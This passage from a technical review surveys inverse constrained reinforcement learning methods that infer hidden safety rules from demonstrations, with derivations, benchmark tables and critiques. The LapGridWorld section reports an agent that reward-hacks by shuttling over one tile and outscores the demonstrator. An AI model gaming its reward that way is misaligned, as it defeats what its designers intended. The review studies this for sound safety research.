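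Without regularisation, the network also ends up banning whatever the demonstrations don't contain. Anwar and colleagues add a penalty of $\delta\,(1-\zeta_\theta(\tau))$ on each sampled trajectory, with $\delta$ below 1, to favour the smallest constraint that explains the data. Its effect may be weaker than intended. If the penalty is averaged over the sampled runs, as the gradient is, lowering C's score raises the likelihood by $p_C/\zeta_C$ per unit and the penalty by only $\delta\,p_C$, where $p_C$ is the share of runs that use C. The gain in likelihood is always larger, so the penalty slows the ban on C without preventing it. The penalty probably does more in a network, which can't set each score separately, because keeping one state's score high also keeps its neighbours' scores high.

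### Training a policy under a guessed constraint

To sample from $\pi_\theta$, the learner first has to train that policy, and this is a constrained reinforcement learning problem of its own. Anwar and colleagues treat $1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ as the cost of a trajectory and solve

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)]+\tfrac1\beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)]-\alpha\big).$$

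The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for breaking the constraint. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the average constraint violation is above the limit $\alpha$ and lowers it when the violation falls below $\alpha$. Between changes to $\lambda$, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves the policy while limiting how far each update can move it. The algorithm also rewards entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, which measures how random the policy is, to keep the policy as random as it should be under the maximum-entropy model.

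The paper lists both the entropy bonus and the budget as zero, which doesn't quite match this account. Without the bonus, PPO optimises for the single best behaviour, while the gradient formula assumes a spread of good and less good ones. And since no policy can meet a zero budget, the Lagrange multiplier can only rise. The method evidently worked anyway, but the trained policy only roughly approximates the one in the derivation.

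The derivation also inherits the limit of Scobee and Sastry's original formula, which holds only when the outcome of every action is certain. According to Liu and colleagues, Baert and others extended the causal-entropy version to continuous states in 2023.

### Reusing old runs

Training a new policy after every small change to the network would take far too long. Anwar and colleagues train one policy, then update the network up to ten times using the same runs. The runs become slightly out of date with each update, so the learner reweights them. Under the maximum-entropy model, a trajectory's probability is its exponentiated reward times its score, divided by $Z$. The reward is the same before and after the update, so it cancels in the ratio, and each step gets the weight

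$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{\zeta_{\text{new}}(s,a)}{\zeta_{\text{old}}(s,a)} .$$

If a step's score falls from 0.8 to 0.2, its samples count a quarter as much, because a newly trained policy would take that step less often. This is importance sampling, and here it relies on $Z$ having hardly changed.

The approximation fails when the constraint has changed a lot, because a few samples then have most of the weight. The learner therefore estimates upper bounds on the KL divergence between the old policy and the one that the new constraint implies, in both directions because the divergence isn't symmetric. It stops updating the constraint when either bound passes its limit (10 in one direction, 2.5 in the other), then trains a new policy and starts again. Performance on the simulated robot HalfCheetah got worse when Anwar and colleagues removed the weights, the early stopping, or both.

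### Three environments and a simple boundary

The first test environment, LapGridWorld, is a track with dollar tiles worth 3 points each. The designer wants the agent to drive clockwise around the track, but an agent trained only on the reward steps back and forth over one tile and earns more than the demonstrator. This is reward hacking, where an agent scores well by behaving in a way the designer didn't intend. The method reached the demonstrator's performance with a single 200-step demonstration.

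The other two environments were HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with 18 state dimensions, and Ant. Both give reward for distance moved in any direction, and moving backwards is easier in both. The hidden rule forbids every position more than three units behind the origin. Anwar and colleagues used 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant. They measured reward in an environment that ends the run at the first violation, and counted violations per time step in one that lets the run continue.

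Anwar and colleagues published the results as learning curves and gave no numbers in the text. On all three tasks, their method and the GAIL variant reached the demonstrator's level, and the plain classifier did much worse. Their method and the GAIL variant differed only in the transfer tests, where the GAIL variant's constraint turned out to be far too broad. The point-like robot has little in common with Ant except a position, so they had to retrain the constraint on the two position coordinates alone. The successful transfer therefore depended partly on people knowing which inputs mattered.

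A straight line across the floor is also one of the simplest possible constraints. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) moved the line from three units behind the origin to one unit behind it in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, and the method recovered it poorly.

### When the rule is a budget

Gaurav and colleagues wanted to learn soft constraints, such as "use no more than three units of energy on average". A soft constraint limits only the demonstrator's average total cost, so one demonstrated visit to a state doesn't prove that the state has no cost, whereas it would under a hard constraint.

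Their method keeps every policy it has trained so far in a set $\Pi$ and alternates two steps. The first finds the best policy under the current cost function and adds it to $\Pi$. The second looks for a new cost function,

$$\max_c\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\alpha .$$

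This makes the lowest constraint value of any policy in the set as high as possible while keeping the demonstrator's within the limit. One after another, the policies that earned more reward than the demonstrator are pushed over the limit. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the process ends with a policy that behaves like the demonstrator, provided there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator.

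The proof uses a cost function that always works, which is the reward itself, scaled so that the demonstrator's total cost is exactly $\alpha$. Any policy that earns more reward than the demonstrator then exceeds the budget. But this cost function only limits the learner to the reward the demonstrator earned, and it contains no information about lions or energy. The theorem therefore guarantees that the learner will end up behaving like the demonstrator, but not that it will find the demonstrator's rule.

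The practical version loses the guarantee. It raises the average cost of a weighted mixture of the past policies, which is easier than finding the one with the lowest cost each time. The mixture gives more weight to policies and runs that differ from the demonstrations, because otherwise the learner would try to raise and lower the cost of the same states at once. Gaurav and colleagues also replaced the Lagrange multiplier in this step with a fixed penalty that applies when the demonstrator's cost exceeds the budget. When they kept the multiplier, it oscillated, and although most demonstrations satisfied the learned constraint at first, fewer and fewer did later.

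They measured the mean squared error between the learned and the true constraint, averaged over five training runs:

| Environment | GAIL variant | Anwar et al.'s method | Soft-constraint method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid world B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Pole balancing, keep right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Pole balancing, stay in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
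| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The soft-constraint method inferred the constraint with the lowest error in every environment, although Gaurav and colleagues concede that the older method may need separate tuning for each one. A more accurate constraint did not always lead to a closer match with the demonstrator's behaviour. On HalfCheetah, the older method's constraint was much less accurate, but the states it visited were closer to the demonstrator's (a distance of 7.5, against 10.2).

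On grid world A, the error fell from 0.08 to 0.02 when one move in ten slipped randomly, probably because the agent saw more of the map, but it returned to 0.08 when half the moves slipped. The learner doesn't infer the budget, so someone has to choose it in advance. With a larger budget, the method assigned high costs to more of the map. On pole balancing, where the pole may start in a costly region, Gaurav and colleagues chose the budget by trying different values.

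### When the order of events matters

All these methods evaluate each state-action pair on its own. They therefore cannot represent a rule like "keep away from the blue area until you have reached the green one", because the same position is forbidden before reaching green and allowed afterwards. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such rules as formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

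Formulas are discrete, so the search has no gradient to follow. Cho and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of formulas, swaps parts between the good ones and makes random changes. A formula's fitness is the share of runs by earlier policies that break it, or zero if any demonstration breaks it. A length penalty favours short formulas. The search alternates with policy training in a two-player game adopted from Kim, Swamy and colleagues.

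To train a policy under such a formula, the learner first translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that records the run's progress (for example, whether the agent has been to green yet). Adding the automaton's state to the agent's own state restores the Markov property. The learner can check whether a run broke the formula only at the end of the run, so it gives each step the average cost of all the recorded runs that contained that step.

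In one navigation task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 from red at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue until coming within 0.08 of green. The method recovered an almost equivalent formula from 20 demonstrations, with thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. It did less well with the rule "visit red, then green, then blue", where 18.5% of the runs that obeyed the learned formula broke the true rule.

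Cho and colleagues compared six methods across four tasks, and this method had the lowest violation rates, at most 32.5% in the training environments. In new environments, all but one of the other methods broke the rule in more than 85.9% of runs. Methods that score each state separately can't express the rule, so they had little chance of following it.

The weakest result came from a task in which a gripper has to slide a thin peg into a shallow hole without losing contact. When the hole was at new angles, 63.3% of runs broke the true rule, mostly by very small amounts. The learned formula seems to be only a small part of the problem. When Cho and colleagues looked only at runs that obeyed one formula learned for this task, 11.2% broke the true rule. Most of the violations probably came from policy training, where the Lagrange multiplier lets the agent accept some violations in exchange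 for reward.

### Caution without an explicit constraint

Papadopoulos and Vouros object to scoring whole trajectories. Multiplying the step scores can be too strict. A trajectory of 100 steps, each with a score of 0.99, has a total score of only 0.37, so the learner treats it as probably forbidden even though each step is almost certainly safe. Multiplying can also be too lenient. With $\beta=1$, a step with a score of 0.5 halves a trajectory's probability, but an extra 0.7 of reward cancels that out.

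Their algorithm, SafeQIL, published in February 2026, works on the value $Q(s,a)$ of single steps. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones. The reward for a step is then a mixture,

$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s),$$

in which the second part is a penalty for being somewhere unfamiliar. At $\phi=0.9$ the agent gets nine-tenths of the task reward and almost no penalty. At $\phi=0.1$ it gets a tenth of the reward and loses about 2.1. A step that leads back to familiar states can still have a high value, so the agent has a reason to recover after straying.

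In a state unlike the demonstrations, SafeQIL also pushes $Q$ down whenever it exceeds the value at the most similar demonstrated state. A maximum-entropy policy chooses actions in proportion to $e^{Q}$, so this penalty keeps high-reward routes through unfamiliar states from becoming too likely. It doesn't exclude them, because training balances the penalty against other terms.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 keyboard-controlled human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. They compared SafeQIL with unconstrained reinforcement learning (SAC), imitation (SAC-GAIL), two settings of Anwar and colleagues' method, and VICRL, a method from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that infers a probability distribution over constraints. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average safety cost per run (lower is safer).

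| Task | SAC | SAC-GAIL | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 27.5 / 49.2 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Point robot, circle | 58.8 / 392.2 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car, press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | 0.1 / 98.2 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car, push a box | 1.5 / 245.4 | 0.8 / 88.0 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

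SafeQIL had a lower average cost than both settings of Anwar and colleagues' method on every task. VICRL did better than SafeQIL on the circle task, earning almost as much reward at less than a fifth of the cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros judge plain imitation the winner on the box-pushing task, since it was less safe but at least earned a positive reward. On the button task, imitation saved slightly more cost per unit of reward lost, and SafeQIL came out ahead only after a correction for variation between training runs.

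The human demonstrator had a safety cost of zero on all four tasks. Only VICRL came close to that, and only on the circle task. SafeQIL's reward was negative on both car tasks.

It is also unclear how much the cap on $Q$ contributes. Removing it slightly lowered the average cost on the goal-reaching task, from 34.2 to 29.0, but made the cost vary much more across the three training runs. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states did more harm, raising the cost to 45.0.

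More demonstrations generally worsened the results. With eight times as many, SafeQIL's cost on the goal-reaching task, after the correction for variation, was slightly higher than SAC's. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that their human demonstrator changed strategy between recording sessions, which left the learner with conflicting examples. In Scobee and Sastry's grid world, where all the demonstrations came from one simulated policy, adding more had reduced the number of false bans.

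Unlike the other methods, SafeQIL learns a policy but no separate constraint, so an engineer has no rule to inspect or impose on another robot. It also treats a state as possibly unsafe because the demonstrator never went there, whether or not going there would have earned more reward. This makes it closer to cautious imitation than to inferring a constraint from a rewarding option that the demonstrator left unused.

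### The price of the nested loop

Anwar and colleagues' method has three nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the constraint, the middle loop adjusts the weight of the penalty for violating it, and the inner loop adjusts the policy. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of three-level optimisation as inherently complex.

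The most obvious drawback is computing time. When Gaurav and colleagues ran the method on a seven-by-seven grid, it took almost 11 hours to complete 200 rounds of 10,000 steps each. On a lane-changing task built from recorded traffic, it took more than 32 hours. Their own method took about an hour and a quarter on the grid and less than two and a half hours on the lane-changing task, but it was the slower of the two on HalfCheetah, at nine and a half hours. The two methods used different code, so these times are only a rough guide.

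The layers also interfere with each other. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the Lagrangian step is sensitive to the initial value of the Lagrange multiplier and to how fast it changes. The trained policy may therefore differ from the demonstrator's even when the constraint is correct. The constraint update uses that difference as evidence, so it may ban something harmless. Constrained policy optimisation, a more careful algorithm for the policy step, was too slow to run inside the loop. Cho and colleagues go back over the constraints from every round and keep the one whose policy acts most like the demonstrator, instead of automatically using the last one.

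One response is to remove a layer of the nested problem by reducing it to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, 2024) reports that this simpler method did as well as the nested methods or better on a range of simulated control tasks. Another response is to accept that the inner policy will be imperfect. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) derives a gradient for the outer problem from a policy that is only roughly optimal and roughly obeys the constraint.

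Neither change removes the need for trial runs, some of which will break the real rule. The gradient lowers the score of the lion's bridge only if the current policy crosses it, so the learner finds each missing ban by training a policy that violates it. This does no harm in a simulator without a lion, but it might on real equipment. For each new hole angle, Cho and colleagues trained the robot arm for four hours on the physical task, using a constraint it had already learned in simulation. The worst likely outcome was a dropped peg. Anwar and colleagues give industrial plant controllers as an example of a setting where even building a simulator is difficult.

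## Can a constraint be learned without unsafe trial runs?

Safe demonstrations show what the demonstrator did, but not the higher-reward options the demonstrator declined. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning finds those options through trial runs. Where a trial run could do real damage, the learner can instead analyse the demonstrations more closely, use old recordings of less careful behaviour, or simulate the alternatives in a model learned from safe data.

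### What a stopping point reveals

An agent moves along a line, and its reward is its position $x$, so it always gains by moving right. If the agent is competent and stops at $x=3$, there must be a limit at 3, because otherwise it would have kept going. An observer can infer this limit without seeing any agent go past 3.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions turn this reasoning into equations. They are conditions that a solution to a constrained optimisation problem must normally satisfy if no small permitted change would improve it. Suppose the hidden rule is $x\le b$, with $b$ unknown. Maximising $x$ is the same as minimising the cost $-x$, and the Lagrangian adds the rule to this cost, weighted by a multiplier $\lambda$:

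$$L=-x+\lambda(x-b).$$

There are four conditions:

- Stationarity: the derivative of $L$ with respect to $x$ is zero, so $-1+\lambda=0$.
- Primal feasibility: the agent obeys the rule, so $x\le b$.
- Dual feasibility: the multiplier is not negative, so $\lambda\ge 0$.
- Complementary slackness: $\lambda(x-b)=0$, so the multiplier can be positive only if the agent is exactly at the limit.

Stationarity gives $\lambda=1$. Because this is positive, complementary slackness requires $b=x=3$. The multiplier is the extra reward the agent would earn for each unit the limit moved to the right.

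Now suppose the reward is $-(x-3)^2$. The agent still stops at 3, but this time because its reward is highest there. The slope of the reward is zero at that point, so $\lambda=0$ and $b$ could be 3 or any larger number. The KKT conditions therefore locate a constraint only where it keeps the demonstrator from getting more reward.

### Solving for the constraint

A robot's trajectory has many steps, and each depends on the one before. The dynamics enter the problem as equations $h(\xi)=0$ that the trajectory $\xi$ must satisfy, with their own multipliers $\nu$, which may be positive or negative. If $J$ is the cost and $g(\xi,\theta)\le 0$ is the hidden rule with unknown parameters $\theta$, stationarity becomes

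$$\nabla J(\xi)+\lambda^{\top}\nabla g(\xi,\theta)+\nu^{\top}\nabla h(\xi)=0 .$$

A planner would know $\theta$ and solve for $\xi$. A constraint learner has $\xi$ from the recording and solves for $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, do this for rules such as "stay out of these boxes", where $\theta$ gives the positions of the sides. This is difficult because some of the conditions are either-or. At each step, either the multiplier is zero or the robot is touching the boundary, and a robot outside a box must be beyond at least one of its sides. Binary variables can represent these choices, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program that commercial software can solve.

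Several values of $\theta$ may fit the demonstrations. To test a particular point, the learner adds the requirement that the point is safe and checks whether any $\theta$ still fits. If none does, the point must be unsafe. Similarly, if no $\theta$ fits when the point is required to be unsafe, the point must be safe. If some $\theta$ fits in each case, the point's status is unknown. These conclusions are correct as long as the demonstrations are locally optimal and the rule has the assumed form, because the true $\theta$ is then one of the values that fit. When the demonstrations aren't locally optimal, the method looks for the $\theta$ that comes closest to satisfying the equations, and the guarantee no longer holds.

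In one test, a robot bartender with seven joints had to deliver drinks without spilling them, hitting the bar or crowding the customer. Chou and colleagues used five imperfect human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality. The program solved for 15 unknown limits in 17.2 seconds, and the resulting safe and unsafe regions matched the true ones. An earlier method, which searched for trajectories that scored better on the task objective than the demonstrations and treated them as unsafe examples, never learned that the bar top or the cabinet was an obstacle.

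Local optimality is a weaker assumption than the near-perfect planning that the 2018 method required, so it supports fewer inferences about constraints. Suppose a demonstrator walks round a box. If they are a perfect planner, every shorter path must be blocked, which can show that a whole area is forbidden. If we assume only that their path is locally optimal, a wall with no thickness that just touches the bend would explain it equally well. But the weaker assumption also guards against one kind of spurious constraint. A demonstrator may go round the left side of an obstacle without noticing a shorter way round the right. A method that assumes perfect planning would infer that the right-hand route is forbidden. The KKT conditions avoid this error because they only compare the path with small variations of itself.

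Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, reduce the computation needed for problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and constraints with straight edges. They minimise the KKT residual, which measures how far the demonstrations are from satisfying the stationarity and slackness equations. Finding the best multipliers for a fixed constraint is a least-squares problem, as is finding the best constraint for fixed multipliers. The algorithm alternates between the two, adding one straight edge at a time until the residual stops falling by much. It always converges, though not necessarily to the best answer.

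With ten demonstrations of a two-dimensional task, Papadimitriou and Li's method identified much more of the safe area than Chou and colleagues' method and wrongly included a similar amount of unsafe area. But the two methods solve different problems. Chou and colleagues' method marks a point as safe only if it is safe under every constraint that fits the demonstrations, whereas Papadimitriou and Li's method returns a single best estimate with no guarantee. In one run with a single noisy demonstration, one of the two edges it inferred was inaccurate.

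### Getting demonstrations to touch the boundary

Papadimitriou and Li chose starting points that would bring the demonstrator into contact with the constraints. They also proved how much contact is enough in the simplest case. If the learner knows how many constraints there are and which steps touched each one, it needs as many independent points of contact as the space has dimensions, just as it takes two points to determine a line.

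Qiu and colleagues automate the choice of start and goal. They represent the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. The algorithm draws several plausible boundaries from this model and finds the most uncertain point on each. It then chooses a start and goal so that the shortest permitted path between them is likely to bend around that point. The demonstrator, who already knows the constraint, performs the new task safely.

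The same principle can locate an obstacle from a single action. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that carry furniture together, where only one robot knows about an obstacle. That robot's safety filter changes its intended action as little as possible to avoid the obstacle. For a round obstacle and simple dynamics, the change points directly away from the obstacle's centre. A teammate that knows the intended action, the obstacle's size and the filter's settings can therefore calculate the centre's position. This works only if the filter has intervened, which is when the multiplier is positive. The teammate must also rule out other reasons for the change, such as keeping in formation.

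All of these methods need a formula for the dynamics, and most also need the general shape of the constraint. Few robots that learn by trial and error have either.

### Using recordings of unsafe behaviour

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) avoids new trial runs by using a fixed dataset. Its method, ICSDICE, represents behaviour by its occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. An occupancy measure is "superior" if some policy could produce it and would earn more reward than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator earned the most reward possible while obeying the constraint, every superior occupancy measure must include at least one forbidden pair. The learner can therefore assign a cost to one or more of the pairs in each superior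 measure, excluding any that the demonstrator visited.

ICSDICE finds superior occupancy measures without running a policy by maximising reward minus a penalty for departing from the recorded data. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the solution within what the dataset covers. The dataset therefore has to contain more than safe demonstrations. If no recording shows anyone on the lion's bridge, ICSDICE has no basis for predicting the reward for crossing it, and the penalty steers it away from that route.

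Learning from recordings of unsafe behavior requires someone to have taken the risk already. Zhang and colleagues used benchmark data from ICSDICE for five simulated robots, in which between 23% and 74% of the steps in the additional recordings broke the hidden rule. Traffic cameras may supply such data for driving, but a new chemical plant has no accident records.

### Simulating what the demonstrator declined to do

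Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. It first trains a neural network on the recorded steps to predict the next state from the current state and action. The network is differentiable, so it can stand in for the missing formula in the KKT conditions.

If the form of the rule is known, the rest of the method is much like Chou and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues tested it with one demonstration for each of four simulated robots. It placed HalfCheetah's hidden wall at −2.98 instead of −3. For a quadcopter avoiding a sphere, it estimated the squared radius correctly as 64, and for a swimming robot its estimate was 0.048 instead of 0.04. It did worse on Ant, probably because the demonstrations were further from optimal, but its error was cautious: it placed the wall at −2.05 instead of −3, which would stop the robot too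 early. ICSDICE, given the same form of rule and more data, placed Ant's wall at −3.99, which would let the robot go almost a full unit too far.

Zhang and colleagues also analyse how errors in the learned dynamics affect this version. Let $\psi$ be the weights of the dynamics network, $z$ the recovered constraint parameters and multipliers, and $F(z,\psi)=0$ the equations that determine them. If the weights move from $\hat\psi$ to a nearby $\psi$, then

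$$\|z(\psi)-z(\hat\psi)\|\le K\,\|\psi-\hat\psi\|+O\big(\|\psi-\hat\psi\|^2\big),\qquad K=\big\|(\nabla_z F)^{-1}\nabla_\psi F\big\| .$$

A small error in the weights therefore shifts the answer by at most about $K$ times the size of that error. This result holds only for small errors, and only when the form of the rule is known and every step is clearly on the boundary or clearly off it. $K$ can be very large when the demonstrations barely determine the constraint.

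When the form is unknown, a second neural network $\hat c$ represents the constraint, with positive values meaning "forbidden". Its training has two parts. The first is a loss based on the KKT conditions, averaged over the demonstrated steps:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{KKT}}=\mathbb E\Big[\|\nabla\hat L_t\|^2+w_p\max(\hat c,0)^2+w_c(\tilde\lambda_t\hat c)^2+w_a|\hat c|\Big].$$

The terms penalise violations of stationarity, demonstrated steps marked as forbidden, violations of complementary slackness, and values of $\hat c$ far from zero. The weights $w$ set their relative importance. A simple formula gives the multiplier $\tilde\lambda_t$ from $\hat c$, so there is no separate equation to solve.

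This loss treats each step separately, whereas the exact conditions link the steps, which lets them account for a driver who brakes well before a wall. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the exact conditions, the calculation failed on two robots and the reward collapsed in the other environments.

The second part of the training supplies examples of forbidden behaviour. The algorithm takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, makes 64 versions by adding random noise to the actions, and simulates these versions and the original actions in the learned model. It scores each run by its reward plus an estimate of how much reward can still follow from its final state, because a robot that sprints for 24 steps and then falls over has not done better than the demonstrator. If a noisy run scores higher than the demonstrator's, the algorithm trains $\hat c$ to be positive on average along that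 run.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this selection rule is sound if the demonstrator is globally optimal and both the dynamics and the estimate of later reward are exact. If a higher-scoring run obeyed the constraint throughout, the demonstrator could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way, and earned more than the optimal trajectory. This is impossible, so the run must violate the constraint somewhere. It need not do so at every step, although the training pushes up the average over all of them.

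### Results against offline methods

Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE and with SMODICE, an imitation method that they adapted to produce a constraint. Both comparison methods also received the additional recordings. In four simulated mazes, they scored each learned map by dividing the area that both it and the true map marked as forbidden by the area that at least one of them marked. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, ICSDICE 0.43 and SMODICE 0.38. A planner spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas with CF-KKT's maps and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE's. Even with the true map, it spent up to 6% of its time there because it cut across corners.

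The harder test used five simulated robot tasks. The table shows how many steps in a 1,000-step run broke the hidden rule, on average.

| Robot and hidden rule | SMODICE | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 86.8 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 124.2 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 82.9 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, wall behind the start | 313.1 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
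| Walker, speed limit | 37.6 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT broke the rule less often than ICSDICE on every task. Training took 5 to 10 minutes per run, while nested methods need hours. CF-KKT learned the constraint without unsafe data, but the violation rates in the table come from policies trained partly on the additional recordings, which contained some unsafe steps. Zhang and colleagues used the learned constraint to remove steps that looked unsafe before training those policies.

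The policy may also cause violations when the constraint is good. On HalfCheetah, CF-KKT's constraint almost always scored forbidden states above permitted ones, and it accepted less of the additional data than the true rule would have. The robot still spent 54 steps per run behind the wall, probably because the policy strayed from its training data. On Hopper, violations fell sharply even though the constraint separated forbidden from permitted states only a little better than chance. It rejected about three-quarters of the additional data, which may have helped simply by keeping the policy close to the demonstrator's behavior.

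Both parts of the training were necessary. Trained with only the simulated alternatives, the network ranked states by danger well but rejected every step in the additional data, and the resulting policies earned very little reward. Trained with only the KKT loss, it was too permissive on four of the five tasks.

### How far to trust the simulated alternatives

Inferring that a behavior is forbidden because it would have been better and the demonstrator didn't do it depends on the learned dynamics being right in places the demonstrator never went. In the robot experiments, motor commands ranged from −1 to 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 2, so over 60% of the altered commands ended up at one of the two extremes. Training data from a skilled robot's movements probably contains little that resembles this, and the model's errors can build up over 24 steps.

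Zhang and colleagues checked the selected runs against the hidden rules and found that, on every task, at least 92% broke the rule at some point. This is encouraging, but the check used simulated states, so it does not establish whether the real robot would have reached them. They also compared the selected runs with the additional recordings, but not with the noisy runs that the selection rule had rejected. If violent movements break a limit on joint speed whether or not they earn more reward, a high percentage is weak evidence that the selection rule itself works.

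Errors in the dynamics model can make the learner infer a false constraint or miss a real one. If the model wrongly predicts that a weak engine could go faster, the learner will infer a speed limit that doesn't exist. If it wrongly predicts that a dangerous shortcut is slow, no simulated run through the shortcut will beat the demonstrator, and the learner will miss the hazard. Each simulation also starts from a demonstrated state and lasts only 24 steps, so it won't reach the lion's bridge if the bridge is further away than that.

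The reward also has to be right. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, and violations on HalfCheetah rose from 54.3 to 133.5. The KKT conditions use the slope of the reward, which a network can get wrong even when its predicted values are accurate. Training the network to also match the slopes reduced violations to 51.1, but on Ant with limited joint speeds they were still 67.0, compared with 15.3 for the true reward. This training requires the slopes of the true reward, which a learner that doesn't know the reward wouldn't have.

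These experiments tested approximations of the right reward. Even a perfect model of the dynamics would not correct for a wrong reward. Suppose the agent on the line stops at 3 because it likes being there, but the learner believes it wants to go as far right as possible. A simulated run to 4 will then look better than the demonstration, and the learner will infer a limit at 3.

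## Which constraints can demonstrations identify?

The false limit in the last example came from a wrong reward. But even if the learner knows the reward and the dynamics, and the demonstrator plans perfectly and never breaks the rule, the demonstrations may still fit many different constraints. A constraint is identifiable if, given the data and the assumptions, no other constraint explains the behaviour equally well, but most constraints are identifiable only in part.

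### What a detour leaves open

A thin wall is ten metres long and marked in metres from its near end. A walker stands one metre west of it, level with the 1-metre mark, and wants to reach the matching point on the east side. They walk 2.83 metres round the near end. Earlier recordings have shown that the ground on both sides is safe.

If the wall had a gap at the $y$-metre mark, the walk through it would be $2\sqrt{1+(y-1)^2}$ metres long. That is shorter than 2.83 metres only when $y$ is between 0 and 2. The detour therefore shows that the first two metres of the wall have no gap, but not whether the other eight have one. A gap at the 5-metre mark would mean a walk of 8.25 metres, so the walker would have ignored it.

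Any learner that reasons this way can show that a state is unsafe only if some trajectory through it costs less than the demonstration. Which states those are depends on the task as well as the obstacle. If the walker started and finished level with the 5-metre mark, every possible crossing would be shorter than going round either end, so one detour would show that the whole wall is unsafe to cross.

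### Only the rim of a forbidden area

Chou and colleagues proved in 2018 how deep into a forbidden area such reasoning can reach. To prove which state on a shortcut is forbidden, the learner must know from other demonstrations that all the rest are safe. The forbidden state then comes directly after a safe state on the path, so it lies within one step of safe ground. If the system moves at most $\Delta x$ per step, then

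$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{learnable}}\subseteq\{x\in\mathcal{A}:\ \text{distance from } x \text{ to the edge of } \mathcal{A}\le\Delta x\},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the true unsafe set and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{learnable}}$ is the part that a learner could ever prove unsafe. For a lake 50 metres across and a robot that moves half a metre per step, this is the outermost half-metre of water. In continuous time the steps become infinitely small, and the provable part shrinks to the shoreline.

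A complete rim would be enough for most purposes, because a robot can't reach the middle of the lake without crossing it. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, and the provable rim usually has gaps. If the cost is path length, walking along a straight shore is already the shortest route, so no shortcut crosses the water there. A path across the lake may be shorter than going round, but it passes through so much unknown water that we can't tell which spot is unsafe. Restrictive dynamics widen the gaps, because a car with a large turning circle can't follow many of the shortcuts a pedestrian could.

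### A guaranteed subset

Chou and colleagues find the provable part with an integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Its variables are the cell labels, with $O(z)=1$ if cell $z$ is unsafe and $O(z)=0$ if it is safe. The requirement that every demonstrated cell is safe and every shortcut contains an unsafe one then becomes

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstration } j}O(z)=0\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{shortcut } k}O(z)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } k .$$

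As in their later KKT method, a cell is guaranteed unsafe if no labelling works with that cell marked safe.

The shortcuts are sampled randomly. The sampler starts with a path that has a lower cost than the demonstration, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, and keeps the result if its cost is still lower and the system could follow it. Long shortcuts are poor evidence. If a path crosses ten cells of unknown status, knowing that at least one is unsafe rules out only one of the 1,024 ways to label them. The sampler therefore also holds most of the demonstration fixed and varies a short piece. When only one cell on the new path is unknown, that cell must be unsafe, which rules out half of the remaining labellings.

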